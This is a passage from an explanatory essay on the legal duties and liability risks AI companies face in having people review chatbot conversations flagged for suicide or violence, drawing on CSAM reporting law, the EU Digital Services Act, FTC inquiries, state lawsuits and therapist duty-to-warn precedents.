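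The bill passed the Assembly, but its author cancelled three Senate committee hearings in June 2026. The legislative session ended on August 31, so the bill has almost certainly died. China's internet regulator published even stricter draft rules in December 2025. They would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly threatened suicide, and the company to contact a guardian or an emergency contact.

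### Reporting without a duty to search

US law requires a company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to NCMEC. If a large company knowingly and wilfully fails to do so, a court can fine it up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. The same statute provides that companies do not have to monitor their users or search for such material.

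One reason for this gap is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable government searches. If the government ordered companies to search everyone's files, courts might treat the companies as its agents and exclude the evidence they found.

Human review can also affect whether police need a warrant to look at reported images. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four images in a man's email to known abuse material, and Google reported them without any employee opening them. A federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to look at the images because nobody at Google had looked first. Other appeals courts have disagreed, but a company that wants its reports to hold up in every court has a reason to have a person open each image.

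EU law imposes a broader duty to report. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. If it does, this duty could have applied to a case like the one OpenAI's staff discussed before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, depending on what they suspected. The same law forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users.

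### Inquiries, lawsuits and promises

Where no statute requires review, governments have pressed companies in other ways. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The companies included Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. They must answer, but the FTC would need to bring a separate legal case to make them change their products.

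The subpoena that several US states sent to OpenAI in June 2026 can't make the company hire more reviewers either. It can force OpenAI to produce records, which could include unpublished figures such as how many reviewers it has and how long cases wait for review.

No statute requires human review, but a lawsuit could lead to a court order that does. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, as Levy reports. Such an order could follow if the states win or OpenAI settles. Privacy law has a precedent in Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC, which required the company to carry out and document a privacy review of every new or modified product before launch.

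After the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI made promises to Canada's government in a letter to the minister for artificial intelligence. Canadian privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require it to. The letter doesn't create a legal requirement either.

The White House has also relied on voluntary commitments, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) contrasts this preference for self-regulation with the laws that California was signing the same week. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards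 for internal controls are due a month later.

An auditor could ask how many flagged conversations went unread, but those standards will determine whether it has to. If a company withdrew from the commitments, the government would have no statute to enforce against it. A company that falsely claimed in public to have kept them would face more legal risk, because the FTC can treat a false claim to consumers as deception.

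### Liability for looking

Companies have a serious objection to a legal duty to review. Once a reviewer opens a conversation, the company knows about the danger. If the reviewer dismisses the case and the user dies, the family can show a jury the decision, when it was made and the reviewer's notes. A company that never reviewed the conversation has no such record. A law that punished every missed case could therefore lead companies to flag fewer conversations and read only what they must.

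Early internet companies could increase their legal liability by reviewing what users posted. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe was not liable for defamatory statements on its service, which it had not reviewed. In 1995 a New York court held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable, largely because Prodigy screened users' posts to keep the service suitable for families. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith. Chatbot companies may not be able to rely on it, because their own products generate the dangerous replies.

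The Raine family's complaint uses such records against OpenAI. Its most damaging figures, the 377 flagged messages and their scores, came from the company's own software. Adam's Law may also discourage companies from looking for threats, since a company's duty to act begins when it "determines" that a threat is credible and imminent, and a company with few reviewers will do so less often.

Some evidence from therapy suggests that a duty to act on what one learns can backfire. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. Many states then required therapists to warn of such threats. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards 2014) compared states as their laws changed and estimated that mandatory warnings increased homicides by 5%, perhaps because patients said less or therapists avoided dangerous patients.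 A 5% increase in all homicides is hard to believe because most killers are not in therapy, but a smaller increase is plausible.

Refusing to review conversations also carries legal risk for a company. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims by Sewell Setzer's mother against Character.AI to proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. That claim depends on whether the design was dangerous, and it doesn't require proof that an employee read her son's messages. The parties settled, so the courts never made a final ruling. But OpenAI has published an estimate that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it would struggle to convince a jury that it didn't know it had such users.

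Lawmakers can protect honest mistakes without protecting neglect, and existing laws contain most of the provisions they would need. US law shields companies from most lawsuits over the child abuse reports they make, unless they act maliciously or recklessly. Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a company does not lose its legal protection merely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. In California, therapists can be held liable for failing to protect a patient's victim only if the patient has made a serious threat against an identifiable person, and they can meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to warn that person and the police.

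A similar rule for chatbots could protect a company from liability for a reviewer's misjudgement if a trained person had read the case within a set time. In the earlier example of 100 emergencies, reviewers read 13.5 without recognizing the danger, and recognized another 36 but acted too late. The rule would protect the company in the first group and leave it liable in the second, which it could reduce by hiring more reviewers. The software missed the other 14.5 emergencies that got no help. For those, the law could require the company to read an audit sample and report the software's estimated recall, instead of making the company pay for each miss.

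Such protection has to depend on the quality of the review, or a company could qualify by looking at each case for ten seconds. Confidentiality involves a similar trade-off. Under Adam's Law, the company publishes only a high-level summary of the audit, and any full report that the attorney general obtains stays confidential. Auditors may write more frankly as a result, but parents choosing a chatbot for their children will not see the full report.
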